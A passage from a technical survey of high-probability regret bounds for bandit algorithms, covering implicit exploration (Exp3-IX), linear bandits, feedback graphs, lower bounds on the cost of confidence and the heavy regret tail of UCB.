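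Σ_t ℓ_t(I_t) ≤ L̃(j) + ln K/η + (η/2 + γ)·Σ_i L̃(i)

This is Exp3's inequality from the previous section with an extra γ. The lemma gives L̃(j) ≤ L(j) + ln(K/δ′)/(2γ) for all actions j at once, an upper bound that Exp3 lacks.

The last sum needs a limit too. Applying the lemma to each action separately would be wasteful, but at most one estimate per round differs from zero, so the supermartingale argument also covers weighted sums over all actions. For any constant weight c between 0 and 2γ, with probability at least 1 − δ′,

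c·Σ_i ( L̃(i) − L(i) ) ≤ ln(1/δ′)

The weight η/2 + γ qualifies if η ≤ 2γ. Using both limits with δ′ = δ/2, and the fact that no total loss exceeds T, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

R_T ≤ ln(2K/δ)/(2γ) + ln K/η + KT·(η/2 + γ) + ln(2/δ)

The luck of the draw needs no extra Azuma–Hoeffding term because the left-hand side already contains the realised loss.

In this bound, 1/(2γ) multiplies ln(1/δ), and the bias adds KTγ. Keeping the bias term to order √T requires γ to be at most of order 1/√T, which makes 1/γ at least of order √T. This produces the term √T·ln(1/δ).

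### Linear or under the root

Neu recommends η = 2γ = √(2·ln K/(KT)), which does not involve δ. Substituting it gives, for every δ,

R_T ≤ 2√(2KT·ln K) + ( √(KT/(2·ln K)) + 1 )·ln(2/δ)

In the coefficient of ln(2/δ), Neu's published theorem has √(2KT/ln K) where this bound has √(KT/(2·ln K)). The published term is valid but twice as large as the last line of the proof requires. In averaged regret, the published confidence term is √(2K/(T·ln K))·ln(2/δ), up to a term of order 1/T, and the proof gives half of it. The theorem and proof differ by the same factor of two in the version for an unknown horizon, which uses η_t = 2γ_t = √(ln K/(Kt)) and has a main term of 4√(KT·ln K).

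A similar coefficient appears when losses arrive late. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) uses implicit exploration with γ = η, and the coefficient of ln(2/δ) in its bound is (1/η + d* + 2)/2, where d* depends on the delays. Without delays, the leading part of this coefficient is again 1/(2γ).

If the learner knows δ, it can choose γ = √(ln(2K/δ)/(2KT)) and leave η as it was. The bound becomes

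R_T ≤ √(2KT·ln(2K/δ)) + √(2KT·ln K) + ln(2/δ)

or about 2√(2K·ln(K/δ)/T) in averaged regret, the form in which Neu compares the algorithm with earlier ones. The logarithm has moved under the root. For 10 actions, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, this bound is about 20,900 and the one tuned without δ about 24,800, against 49,400 and 39,100 for Exp3.P.

With u = ln(2K/δ), the part of the bound that depends on γ is KTγ + u/(2γ). For a fixed γ, this is a straight line in u with slope 1/(2γ). Choosing the best γ for each u gives the curve √(2KTu), and each line touches the curve only at the u for which its γ is best. A learner tuned for one δ therefore still has a guarantee at every other δ, but that guarantee is given by the line, which is looser than the curve.

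Tuning for the wrong δ often does little harm. In the same example, choosing γ for δ = 0.05 gives KTγ + u/(2γ) ≈ 20,800 at δ = 10^(−6), compared with 18,300 for the best γ. According to *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (2016), such high-probability bounds can be improved only a little.

The term linear in ln(2/δ) shrinks when the learner competes with a harder benchmark, the best sequence of actions that switches at most S times. Neu's variant for this problem uses η = 2γ = √(2(S + 1)·ln K/(KT)), so γ grows with S and 1/γ shrinks. With four switches, 10 actions and a million rounds, the published main term rises from about 13,600 to 79,300, but the coefficient of ln(2/δ) falls by a factor of √5.

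Implicit exploration favours rare actions because dividing by p + γ lowers their estimated losses, but the same division would lower estimated rewards and make rare actions look worse. *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2026), which studies problems where actions also change the state the learner faces next, corrects this by adding a bonus. The estimate is (r + 3γ/2)/(p + γ) for the action played and (3γ/2)/(p + γ) for the others. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true total reward then exceeds the estimated total by at most ln(1/δ)/γ. This bound has the same form as Exp3.P's lemma, with γ in place of β.

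### Neu's experiment

Neu compared Exp3, Exp3.P and Exp3-IX on a problem with 10 actions and a million rounds. All losses were 0 or 1, drawn independently with these means:

| Actions | Mean loss, first half | Mean loss, second half | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500,000 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 400,000 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 350,000 |

Action 9 is the best by a gap of 0.1 until the losses shift halfway through. Action 10 then improves sharply, but its total loss falls below that of action 9 only around round 833,000. Always playing action 9 would give an expected regret of about 50,000, and switching to action 10 at the shift would give about −100,000. The problem is similar to, but milder than, the two-armed construction that defeats Exp3, since in both an action that was bad early on becomes the best.

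Neu multiplied each algorithm's theoretical learning rate by factors from 0.01 to 100 and measured regret halfway through and at the end, with 50 runs per setting. Exp3-IX used γ = η/2, while Exp3.P used β = η and an exploration share of Kη. Exp3-IX performed much better than Exp3.P and was much more robust than Exp3 after the losses shifted.

Fifty runs are enough to show the typical spread of the regret but give little information about failures that occur once in a thousand runs, where the bounds for the three algorithms differ most. The experiment also covers only one sequence of means. It is better evidence that forced exploration increases regret than that Exp3-IX's tail is as thin as its theorem guarantees.

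In several experiments, Neu also noticed that the algorithms with implicit exploration still played every action roughly √T times, although nothing forces them to. A likely reason is that exponential weights keeps playing an action until its estimated loss exceeds the leader's by several multiples of 1/η, and 1/η is of order √T. Neu left open whether that many plays are necessary for near-optimal guarantees.

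### Linear bandits

With K unrelated actions, regret grows like √K, which is too large for a commuter choosing among millions of routes through a city. But the routes share roads, and a route's delay is the sum of the delays on its roads. A linear bandit models this structure. Each action is a vector a in d dimensions, the opponent picks a vector y_t in each round, and the loss is their inner product, which lies between −1 and 1. The learner sees only the loss of the action it chose.

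If x_t is the mean and H_t the covariance matrix of the learner's action distribution, then H_t^(−1)·(a_t − x_t) times the observed loss is an estimate of y_t. For a comparison action u, the variance of the estimated loss difference between u and x_t is at most

v_t(u) = (u − x_t)ᵀ·H_t^(−1)·(u − x_t)

which is large if u lies in a direction that the learner rarely tries. It plays the role of 1/p.

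Implicit exploration does not carry over directly because its proof relies on non-negative losses. *Return of the bias* (Zimmert and Lattimore, 2022) returns to an explicit bias. Its learner runs follow-the-regularised-leader on the estimated losses minus a bias that favours uncertain directions. The bias contributes −η·Σ_t v_t(u) to the regret bound against every u, while a concentration inequality limits the noise to η·Σ_t v_t(u) + ln(1/δ)/η. The two sums cancel, as the bonus and the variance do in Exp3.P, leaving ln(1/δ)/η.

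Because there may be infinitely many actions, the proof takes a union bound over a fine grid of at most (6√T)^d points. With η = √(ln(T/δ)/T), the regret is of order d·√(T·ln(T/δ)), which is the best possible for general action sets up to logarithmic factors. With η = √(ln T/T), which does not depend on δ, the last line of the proof gives a confidence term of 2√(T/ln T)·ln(1/δ), plus √(2T·ln(1/δ)) for random sampling. The bound therefore again has a term linear in ln(1/δ), and its coefficient does not grow with d.

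Zimmert and Lattimore know of no efficient implementation of this algorithm. They also give a polynomial-time method with regret of order d²·√(T·ln(T/δ)). The best earlier polynomial-time method, by Lee and colleagues, had a factor of d^(7/2) instead of d². For a finite set of K actions, a version of exponential weights achieves regret of order √(dT·ln(K/δ)), but it stores one weight per action.

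*An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni, 2026) removes that obstacle for a learner that picks m of d items and sees only their total loss. With d = 50 and m = 10, there are about 10 billion actions. In the earlier method, the bias is a quadratic function of the action, so the updated distribution no longer has a simple form. Bacchiocchi and colleagues replace the bias with a slightly larger one that is a sum over the chosen items. The distribution then needs only d parameters, and the regret is still of order √(dT·ln(K/δ)). Their proof gives a constant of 160, so in this example with δ = 0.001 the bound is vacuous until T reaches about 10 million. They also prove that no learner can remove ln K from this bound against adaptive opponents.

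On the unit ball, a better rate is possible. Mayo (2026), in *Curvature-Matched Exploration*, proves that with probability at least 1 − δ, and for every horizon at once, the regret is at most a constant times

√( dT·ln(eT)·( ln(e/δ) + ln ln(e²T) ) )

The previous best high-probability bound was of order d·√T, so the dependence on d is now 10 times smaller in 100 dimensions. Bubeck and colleagues proved a bound of order √(dT) on expected regret in 2012 but left the high-probability version open. The extra √d in the earlier high-probability bound came from covering the ball with a grid and treating each grid point separately. Mayo instead bounds the estimation error as a single vector, which controls the comparison with every point of the ball at once.

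Mayo's learner plays the action that currently looks best with probability 1 − p and explores with probability p. When it explores and observes a loss Y, it divides by p + νY² instead of p in its estimate, where ν is a small coefficient. Neu asked in 2015 whether implicit exploration could help with linear bandits, and Mayo's result shows that it can when the action set is a ball. The learner's parameters depend on δ, which is consistent with ln(1/δ) appearing under the square root in the bound.

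Limiting the size of the estimates also matters when an opponent tampers with the feedback. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) lets the opponent alter the observed rewards after seeing the learner's action, by at most C in total. The opponent can wait until the learner plays an action that had a small probability p, and importance weighting then multiplies the tampering by 1/p. Under implicit exploration, this factor could still be as large as 1/γ, which is of order √T. Di and Gu's estimator assigns each action a radius and uses it in place of the inverse probability. With high probability, the regret is of order √(dT·ln K) + dC up to logarithmic factors, and the dC term cannot be avoided.

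### Feedback graphs

In problems between full and bandit feedback, playing an action reveals the losses of some other actions. A feedback graph describes such a problem with an arrow from i to j if playing i reveals the loss of j. Regret depends on the graph's independence number α, the size of the largest set of actions with no arrows between them. It is 1 under full feedback and K under bandit feedback.

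If every action reveals its own loss, the only change Exp3-IX needs is to divide the observed loss by W_t(i) + γ, where W_t(i) is the probability of seeing the loss of i from any action. For a fixed graph, Neu proved a high-probability bound of order √(αT) + K, up to logarithmic factors. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) explains that the regret of an earlier algorithm, ELP.P, grows with the size of the largest acyclic subgraph, which can be much larger than α.

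The added K comes from the proof. When the learner sees several losses in one round, several estimates can be non-zero at once, and the lemma for weighted sums does not apply, so Neu uses the single-action lemma K times. The added K matters little with 10 actions, but in some applications each node of the graph is a policy, and there may be exponentially many policies.

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Improved High-Probability Regret for Adversarial Bandits with Time-Varying Feedback Graphs*, show that the same algorithm does better than this. They apply a strengthened form of Freedman's inequality to the combined error of all the estimates. For graphs that change from round to round, with independence numbers α_t, the regret is of order

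√( Σ_t α_t·ln(1/δ) ) + max_t α_t·ln(1/δ)

up to logarithmic factors in K and T. The algorithm's parameters depend on δ here. K now enters only through logarithms.

Some actions do not reveal their own loss. For example, a factory learns the loss from shipping an item only if it tests the item instead, so a learner that ships almost every time gets almost no information about whether shipping is still a good idea. Optimism would make this worse, so Luo and colleagues add a positive bias, proportional to 1/W_t(i), to the estimated loss of any such action that the learner plays with probability above one half. This pessimistic estimator pushes the learner away from the action often enough to check its loss, and the regret bound keeps the same order as before.

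If some actions do not reveal their own loss and are not revealed by all the other actions, even the best expected regret grows like T^(2/3). For these graphs, Luo and colleagues give the first algorithm with a near-optimal high-probability bound, which is of order (Σ_t d_t)^(1/3)·T^(1/3) up to lower-order terms. Here d_t is the smallest number of actions that together reveal the loss of every action that does not reveal its own.

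## Lower bounds on the cost of confidence

Under bandit feedback, no learner can keep its regret below order √(KT·ln(1/δ)) with probability 1 − δ on every loss sequence. If a learner's expected regret is of order √(KT), its regret must reach order √(KT)·ln(1/δ) with probability of order δ. The linear dependence on ln(1/δ) in the regret bounds for Exp3.P and Exp3-IX is therefore not just an artefact of the proofs. Three papers from 2026 state lower bounds for other settings, but one of the proofs fails.

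### What coin flips already force

Part of the confidence term is unavoidable, whatever feedback the learner receives. Suppose a fair coin decides in each round which of two actions has loss 1 and which has loss 0. Whatever the learner does, its loss in each round is a fair coin flip, so its total loss over T rounds has mean T/2 and standard deviation √T/2. The two actions' total losses add up to T, so the better action's is at most T/2. Over a million rounds, the learner's regret therefore reaches 3.09·500 = 1,545 with probability at least about 0.001. This probability is an average over the coin flips, so for at least one fixed sequence of flips, the learner has at least the same probability of regret this large.

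At δ = 0.001, Hedge's upper bound has a confidence term of 1,858, so there is little room for improvement under full feedback. But the coin argument doesn't produce the factor of √K that appears in the upper bounds for bandit feedback.

### A square root for every bandit learner

Gerchinovitz and Lattimore supplied the missing factor in *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*. Their Theorem 1 covers every bandit algorithm, including those that know δ. If K ≥ 2, δ < 1/4 and T ≥ 32(K − 1)·ln(2/δ), there is a loss sequence, fixed in advance, for which

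P( R_T ≥ √((K − 1)·T·ln(1/(4δ)))/27 ) ≥ δ/2

The proof uses random losses. In each round, the opponent draws one value Z_t from a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance σ² = 1/(32·ln 2), a standard deviation of 0.21. Every action's loss is Z_t minus a small discount, cut off at 0 and 1. The proof compares two environments with different discounts:

| | Action 1 | Action i | All other actions |
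|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | Δ | 0 | 0 |
| Environment i | Δ | 2Δ | 0 |

Action 1 is best in environment 1, and action i is best in environment i. The learner can tell the two environments apart only by playing action i, because every other action is identical in both.

In environment 1, the algorithm plays actions 2 to K at most T times in total, so it plays at least one of them at most T/(K − 1) times in expectation. The opponent knows the algorithm, so it can pick that action as i.

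How much can the learner find out from so few plays? The standard measure is relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions P and Q of the same data,

KL(P, Q) = E_P[ ln( P(data)/Q(data) ) ]

This is the average strength of the evidence against Q when the data come from P. For one normal observation whose mean shifts by 2Δ, it is (2Δ)²/(2σ²) = 2Δ²/σ², and cutting off the losses can only reduce it. The contributions of successive rounds add up. Plays of other actions contribute nothing, and neither do the learner's random draws, since the learner follows the same rule in both environments. Hence

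KL ≤ 2TΔ²/(σ²·(K − 1))

The next step turns relative entropy into a limit on what any test can achieve. For every event A,

P(A) + Q(not A) ≥ ½·e^(−KL(P, Q))

To see why, let p and q be the probabilities of each outcome. The left-hand side is at least the sum of min(p, q) over all outcomes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σ√(pq))² is at most Σ min(p, q) times Σ max(p, q), and the last factor is at most 2. Finally, Σ√(pq) is the mean under P of e^(−½·ln(p/q)), which is at least e^(−KL/2) because the exponential function is convex. Pinsker's more familiar inequality gives only a trivial bound once KL exceeds 2, and here KL is ln(1/(4δ)), which is 5.5 at δ = 0.001.

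Let A be the event that the learner plays action 1 in at most half of the rounds. This is a mistake in environment 1, and its opposite is a mistake in environment i. With

Δ = σ·√( (K − 1)·ln(1/(4δ))/(2T) )

the relative entropy is at most ln(1/(4δ)), so the two mistakes have a combined probability of at least 2δ and one of them has a probability of at least δ. Either mistake gives a regret of at least ΔT/4, except in runs where the cut-off at 0 and 1 shrinks the differences between actions unusually often. These runs have a probability of at most δ/2, which leaves δ/2. Substituting Δ gives the theorem, and averaging over the random losses again yields one fixed sequence.

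With 10 actions, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, Δ is about 0.00106. Action i gets at most 111,000 plays on average, too few to detect a difference of 0.0021 under noise of 0.21 with the required certainty. The theorem guarantees a regret of at least 261 with probability at least 0.0005. At that failure probability, the upper bound for a suitably tuned Exp3-IX is about 21,400, roughly 80 times the lower bound, although the two bounds have nearly the same form. At this confidence level, the coin argument gives a larger lower bound than the theorem for K below about 360.

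The construction also shows how much harder bandit feedback is than full feedback. Under full feedback, the learner could subtract two losses from the same round to cancel the common value Z_t, so one round would normally reveal the best action. A bandit learner never sees two losses from the same round. As Gerchinovitz and Lattimore point out, it therefore cannot guarantee regret proportional to the range of the losses within a round, or bounded regret when one action is best in every round, though both guarantees are available under full feedback. In both cases, some loss sequence forces an expected regret of order √(KT).

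### Low expected regret and the linear term

Theorem 1 allows a learner to explore as much as it likes. Theorem 2 considers a learner whose expected regret is at most C·√((K − 1)T) on every loss sequence. If T ≥ 32·ln(2/δ) and √((K − 1)/T)·ln(1/(4δ)) ≤ C, there is a loss sequence with

P( R_T ≥ √((K − 1)T)·ln(1/(4δ))/(203·C) ) ≥ δ/2

The proof keeps the two environments and changes only the estimate of how often the learner plays action i. In environment 1, each play of an action other than action 1 adds at least 7Δ/8 to the expected regret, where the factor 7/8 allows for the cut-off. The learner can therefore afford at most 8C·√((K − 1)T)/(7Δ) such plays on average. At least one of the K − 1 actions gets no more than its equal share, so

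KL ≤ [ 8C·√(T/(K − 1))/(7Δ) ]·2Δ²/σ² = (16C/(7σ²))·Δ·√(T/(K − 1))

In Theorem 1 the relative entropy grew like Δ², but here it grows only like Δ. A larger difference between the actions makes each play more informative, but each play also adds more regret, so the learner makes fewer of them. For the relative entropy to equal ln(1/(4δ)), Δ must now be proportional to ln(1/(4δ)) instead of its square root, and so the regret of ΔT/4 is also proportional to ln(1/(4δ)).

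Hedge avoids the linear term because it sees every loss without having to pay for exploration.

The linear lower bound closely matches the all-δ upper bounds. When tuned without δ, Exp3.P and Exp3-IX have C of order √(ln K). For such learners, the lower bound has a term of order √(KT/ln K)·ln(1/δ), the same order as the confidence term in their upper bounds.

### The price of not knowing δ

Theorem 2 applies whether or not the learner knows δ, so a learner tuned for one δ must pay in some other way. Suppose that on every loss sequence its regret exceeds H·√((K − 1)T) with probability less than δ/2. Theorem 2 then implies, for large enough T,

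C·H > ln(1/(4δ))/203

An all-δ algorithm keeps C constant while H grows like ln(1/δ). If the learner knows δ, both can grow like √(ln(1/δ)). Exp3-IX has this second scaling when its bias parameter γ depends on δ, because a larger γ raises the bound on its expected regret. A learner that knows δ can choose how much extra expected regret to accept for a thinner tail at that δ.

Corollary 3 draws the consequence for a single algorithm. For any p < 1 and any constant C, no algorithm satisfies

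P( R_T ≥ C·√((K − 1)T)·(ln(1/δ))^p ) ≤ δ

for all T, K, δ and loss sequences. Suppose one did. Integrating its tail over δ would give an expected regret of at most C·√((K − 1)T), because the integral of (ln(1/δ))^p from 0 to 1 is at most 1. By Theorem 2, its regret would reach √((K − 1)T)·ln(1/(4δ))/(203·C) with probability at least δ/2. The assumed bound, applied at δ/3, allows only C·√((K − 1)T)·(ln(3/δ))^p. For small enough δ the linear expression is larger, which is a contradiction.

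The constants in these results are too small for them to matter at ordinary confidence levels. Even with C = 1, Theorem 2 gives a stronger bound than Theorem 1 only when δ is below about 10^(−25). For p = 1/2 and C = 1, the contradiction in Corollary 3 appears only when ln(1/δ) exceeds about 41,000, which takes more than 10^10 rounds with 10 actions. The corollary rules out a square-root formula that holds for every δ, but not one that holds for all δ above 10^(−6). Any bound of the form a + b·ln(1/δ) that holds for every δ implies a square-root bound on that smaller range, with a larger constant.

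### Strongly convex losses

Zhang and colleagues claim a linear confidence cost for online convex optimization when the learner sees only the value of the loss at the point it played. Their Theorem 2 concerns α-strongly convex losses on an interval of length D, with normal noise of standard deviation σ in the observed values. For every learner, they state, there is an environment in which

P( R_T ≥ (r/(8c))·ln(1/δ) ) ≥ δ, with r = σ²·ln 2/(2αD²)

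for every δ between T^(−c/ln 2) and 1/4. Here c is the relative entropy between coins with bias 1/8 and 1/4. They give its value as 0.0469, but (7/8)·ln(7/6) − (1/8)·ln 2 is 0.0482.

The proof in their appendix divides the game into about log₂ T epochs, each twice as long as the one before. In each epoch, the loss is minimized either at 0 or at a point so close to 0 that the learner picks the wrong one with probability at least 1/4. Each mistake adds at least r to the regret. With probability at least 1 − e^(−c·log₂ T), the learner makes a mistake in at least an eighth of the epochs.

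The range of δ is empty until T reaches about 450 million (or about 800 million with the published value of c), because its lower end, T^(−0.07), exceeds 1/4 for smaller T. The range includes δ = 0.01 only once T reaches about 5·10^28.

Where the theorem applies, the bound is tiny. It is largest at the smallest allowed δ, where it equals σ²·ln T/(16αD²). With the values from the paper's bandit experiment, α = 1, D = 2 and σ = 0.3, that is 0.03 over a billion rounds. Zhang and colleagues describe order √T as the optimal rate for bandit convex optimization, and √T is about 31,600 here.

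The theorem also describes typical regret instead of the tail. The proof shows that regret reaches order ln T with probability at least 1 − δ, and the final statement weakens this to δ. The ln(1/δ) term appears only because the proof sets δ = e^(−c·log₂ T), which makes ln(1/δ) a constant multiple of ln T. The theorem is therefore consistent with a learner whose regret is of order ln T in every run.

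A more serious problem with the benchmark is that the proof compares the learner with the best point of each epoch and adds up the differences, but regret compares it with one point for the whole game. A fixed point cannot follow the changing minimum either. Adding up the epochs shows that a learner that plays 0 in every round has regret at most about 4σ²/(αD²) against the best fixed point in every environment of the construction, however large T is. These environments therefore cannot force regret of order ln T on every learner, and the proof fails.

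In their experiment, Zhang and colleagues simulated 20,000 runs of 2,000 rounds. The upper quantiles of the regret grew roughly linearly in ln(1/δ) for a learner that estimated gradients from single values, and like √ln(1/δ) for one that saw noisy gradients. This offers some support for a linear dependence on ln(1/δ) with bandit feedback, but it comes from one algorithm, and a lower bound must hold for all of them. The linear term also isn't necessarily larger than the square-root term for noisy gradients, which is multiplied by √T.

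### Adaptive opponents and ln K

Gerchinovitz and Lattimore's lower bound contains ln(1/δ), while the upper bounds for Exp3.P and Exp3-IX contain ln(K/δ). An algorithm by Audibert and Bubeck closes this gap against opponents that fix their losses in advance, with regret of order √(KT·ln(1/δ)). Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can close it against adaptive opponents.

Their theorem concerns the previous section's problem of picking m of d items. For every learner, even one that knows δ, there is an adaptive opponent that makes the regret at least of order √(dT·ln(K/δ)) with probability at least δ, where K is the number of possible selections. This holds for every m from 1 to d − 1, every δ below some universal constant, and every T above a threshold that is polynomial in d, m and ln(1/δ). The case m = 1 is the ordinary bandit problem with K = d actions.

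When m = 1, the opponent secretly favours about K/32 of the actions. Each favoured action's loss is discounted by at most ε until the learner has played it 4T/K times, so the learner gets a discount in at most T/8 rounds. If the learner plays even one favoured action fewer than 4T/K times, that action keeps its discount to the end, and its total loss is lower than the learner's by order εT.

To avoid this, the learner has to find every favoured action among K candidates, so its probability of missing each one must be at most of order 1/K. By the same reasoning as in Theorem 1, this requires relative entropy of order ln K for each action. But only an action's first 4T/K plays provide evidence, and they yield relative entropy of order ε²T/K. If the opponent sets ε to a small multiple of √(K·ln K/T), the learner probably misses at least one favoured action, and its regret is of order √(KT·ln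 K).

The benchmark action beats the learner only because the learner rarely played it. If the learner had played it in every round, the discount would have ended after 4T/K rounds. This is the difficulty with regret against adaptive opponents discussed in the first section, and the extra ln K depends on it.

The proof also uses this opponent only when m/d is at most 2^(−32), which for ordinary bandits means more than four billion actions. With fewer actions, ln K is at most about 22, so the theorem's unspecified constant can absorb it. For larger m/d, a fixed opponent is enough, because ln K is then of order d and a regret of order m·√T has the right form. The theorem therefore establishes how the best possible bound grows with K, but it gives no useful numerical bound for 10 actions or even a million.

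### Several optimal actions

In the problems so far, a confidence term of order √(KT) or √(KT·ln(1/δ)) accompanies a main term of similar size. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms*, study a problem in which the expected regret can be far smaller than the regret of the bad runs. Rewards are random, A of the K actions share the highest mean reward, and regret is the sum of gaps. The best possible expected regret is, up to logarithmic factors,

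((K − A)/√(KA))·√T

Suppose that 999 of K = 1,000 actions are optimal. The learner can pick two actions at random and run a standard bandit algorithm on just those two. In 99.8% of runs both are optimal and the regret is zero. In the other 0.2%, one is suboptimal, and if the gap between them is of order 1/√T, the regret is of order √T. The expected regret is thus of order √T/K, but only because most runs have no regret, as with the toy learner of the first section.

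Ji and colleagues prove that every algorithm with such a low expected regret has the same weakness. Suppose that A > K/2 and that the expected regret is at most Γ·((K − A)/K)·√T on every problem with A optimal actions. If T is at least of order Γ²·ℓ, where ℓ = ln(16K/(K − A)), there is such a problem in which

P( regret ≥ 0.009·√T/(Γ·ℓ) ) ≥ (K − A)/(32K)

Suppose all K actions are equally good, and let ρ = (K − A)/K. Some set S of K − A actions then gets at least a share ρ of all plays on average. If the learner played S about ρT times in every run, the opponent could make the actions in S worse by a gap of order 1/√(ρT), which is too small to detect in ρT plays. The regret would then be of order √(ρT) in every run, far above the permitted ρ·√T when ρ is small. The learner must therefore concentrate its plays of S in a few runs. In a share of runs of order ρ, it plays S for a large part of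 the game, and a gap of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, makes the regret in those runs nearly √T.

Therefore, no bound of order ρ·√T can hold with high probability, even if it is multiplied by a power of ln(1/δ). At a δ slightly below ρ/32, the regret must be of order √T up to logarithmic factors, while a power of ln(1/δ) is far too small to make up for the factor ρ. Because of the constants, the effect again appears only when ρ is small enough. With 1,000 actions and one bad one, the guaranteed regret in the bad runs is about √T/(1,080·Γ), which is no more than the permitted mean of Γ·√T/1,000. With a million actions and one bad one, it is about √T/(1,850·Γ), compared with a permitted mean of Γ·√T/1,000,000.

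Standard algorithms based on confidence intervals avoid such runs. For every δ, their regret is at most of order √(KT) with probability at least 1 − δ, up to logarithmic factors in T and 1/δ, but they do not achieve the much smaller expected regret.

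## Stochastic bandits: logarithmic expected regret and its tail

If each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, a learner can keep its expected regret at order ln T, below the order √T that an arbitrary opponent can force. But for such a learner, the probability of regret proportional to T falls only like a power of 1/T. Learners with expected regret of order √T can reduce this probability to about e^(−√T).

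### The UCB rule

In a stochastic bandit, arm i pays rewards with a fixed mean μ(i) and independent noise. Regret here is the sum of gaps from the first section, with the highest mean reward as the benchmark. The noise is σ-sub-Gaussian, so the average of n rewards falls short of the true mean by more than σ√(2·ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at most δ. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule plays each arm once and from then on always plays the arm with the highest index, which is

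average reward so far + σ√(2·ln(1/δ)/n)

where n is the number of times the learner has played that arm. The second term is the confidence width. A rarely played arm has a large width, so the learner tries it again unless its average is very poor. δ is an input to the algorithm.

With two arms and gap Δ, regret has two sources. The learner has to play the worse arm until its width is small compared with Δ, which takes of order σ²·ln(1/δ)/Δ² plays and adds regret of order σ²·ln(1/δ)/Δ. The other source is bad luck with the better arm. The probability that its index ever falls more than Δ/2 below its mean is at most

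Σ_n exp( −n·(Δ/2 + σ√(2·ln(1/δ)/n))²/(2σ²) ) ≤ δ·Σ_n e^(−nΔ²/(8σ²)) ≤ 8σ²δ/Δ²

Each such run has regret of at most ΔT, so these runs add at most 8σ²·Tδ/Δ to the expected regret. The total is of order

(σ²/Δ)·( ln(1/δ) + T·δ )

This is smallest at δ = 1/T, where the expected regret is of order (σ²/Δ)·ln T.

For normal rewards with standard deviation 1, the regret of UCB divided by ln T converges to 2/Δ, an earlier result of Fan and Glynn that they cite in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (2021). The regret's fluctuations around (2/Δ)·ln T are approximately normal with variance 8·ln T/Δ². With a gap Δ of 0.1 and a million rounds, a typical run has a regret of about 276, give or take 105.

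### An unlucky start

The typical run says little about the worst ones. Suppose that after m plays the better arm's average is so low that its index is below the worse arm's true mean. The worse arm's index almost never falls below that mean, so the learner does not play the better arm again, and its regret is close to ΔT. For this to happen, the better arm's average must be too low by Δ plus the width, which has probability at most

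exp( −m·(Δ + σ√(2·ln(1/δ)/m))²/(2σ²) ) = δ·exp( −Δ√(2m·ln(1/δ))/σ − mΔ²/(2σ²) )

Apart from the last factor, this is δ itself.

In the example with δ = 10^(−6), a first reward at least 5.36 below the mean is enough to cause a run with a regret of about 100,000. Such a reward has probability about 4·10^(−8), and summing over all m gives a total probability of at most 5·10^(−7) for these runs. They add at most 0.05 to an expected regret of 276.

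A smaller δ makes such runs rarer but raises the regret of every run in proportion to ln(1/δ). Reducing δ from 10^(−6) to 10^(−12) doubles the typical regret. A failure probability of e^(−√T), which is e^(−1000) here, would raise it from 276 at δ = 10^(−6) to about 20,000.

### Why logarithmic regret forces a heavy tail

Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári found signs of this conflict in 2009. According to Fan and Glynn, they proved an upper bound on the tail of a version of UCB for bounded rewards. The bound decays polynomially, with a larger exponent when the algorithm explores more. An upper bound cannot establish that the tail is that heavy, but Fan and Glynn proved the lower bound, which applies to every algorithm with the smallest possible expected regret.

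That minimum comes from a theorem of Lai and Robbins (1985). A learner whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T on each problem in a class must play each suboptimal arm at least about ln T/d times on average, where d is the relative entropy between that arm's reward distribution and the best arm's. Fan and Glynn call an algorithm optimised if it attains this bound. Their proof for two arms has three steps.

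1. Change the better arm's mean from μ_1 to some value μ′ below μ_2. The better arm is now the worse one, so an optimised algorithm plays it only about ln T/d(μ′, μ_2) times, and the other arm in nearly all rounds.
2. The two problems differ only in the rewards of those few plays, and each play provides evidence of d(μ′, μ_1) on average. The same course of events therefore has a probability of at least about exp(−d(μ′, μ_1)·ln T/d(μ′, μ_2)) in the original problem, where it means regret proportional to T.
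3. Choose the μ′ that makes this probability largest. For normal rewards, the ratio of the two relative entropies is ((μ_1 − μ′)/(μ_2 − μ′))², which approaches 1 as μ′ goes to minus infinity.

For normal rewards, the probability of linear regret is at least about 1/T. Markov's inequality, applied to an expected regret of order ln T, gives an upper bound of order ln T/T, so the two bounds nearly agree. More generally, P(regret > x) is approximately 1/x for every x from a small power of T up to a constant fraction of T, in the sense that the ratio of their logarithms tends to 1 as T grows.

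As a result, the mean of the squared regret grows at least roughly like T, although the variance that describes typical runs is of order ln T. Exp3's variance is even larger, of order T². Fan and Glynn show that in runs with large regret, the averages of the suboptimal arms stay close to their true means, so the learner must have underestimated the best arm. Underestimating the best arm takes only of order ln T unlucky rewards, whereas overestimating a bad arm for the whole game would take of order T lucky ones.

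The tail is somewhat lighter for rewards of 0 or 1, because rewards can't fall below 0. Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and the learner uses KL-UCB, an optimised version of UCB that measures the width by relative entropy. Over T = 10^6 rounds, 27 zeros in a row at the start lower the better arm's index to 0.4005, and the worse arm's index normally stays above that until the end. The probability of 27 zeros is 2^(−27), or about 7·10^(−9), which is roughly T^(−1.36). Fan and Glynn's exponent for such rewards, ln(1 − μ_1)/ln(1 − μ_2), is also about 1.36 here. The exponent approaches 1 as the two means get closer.

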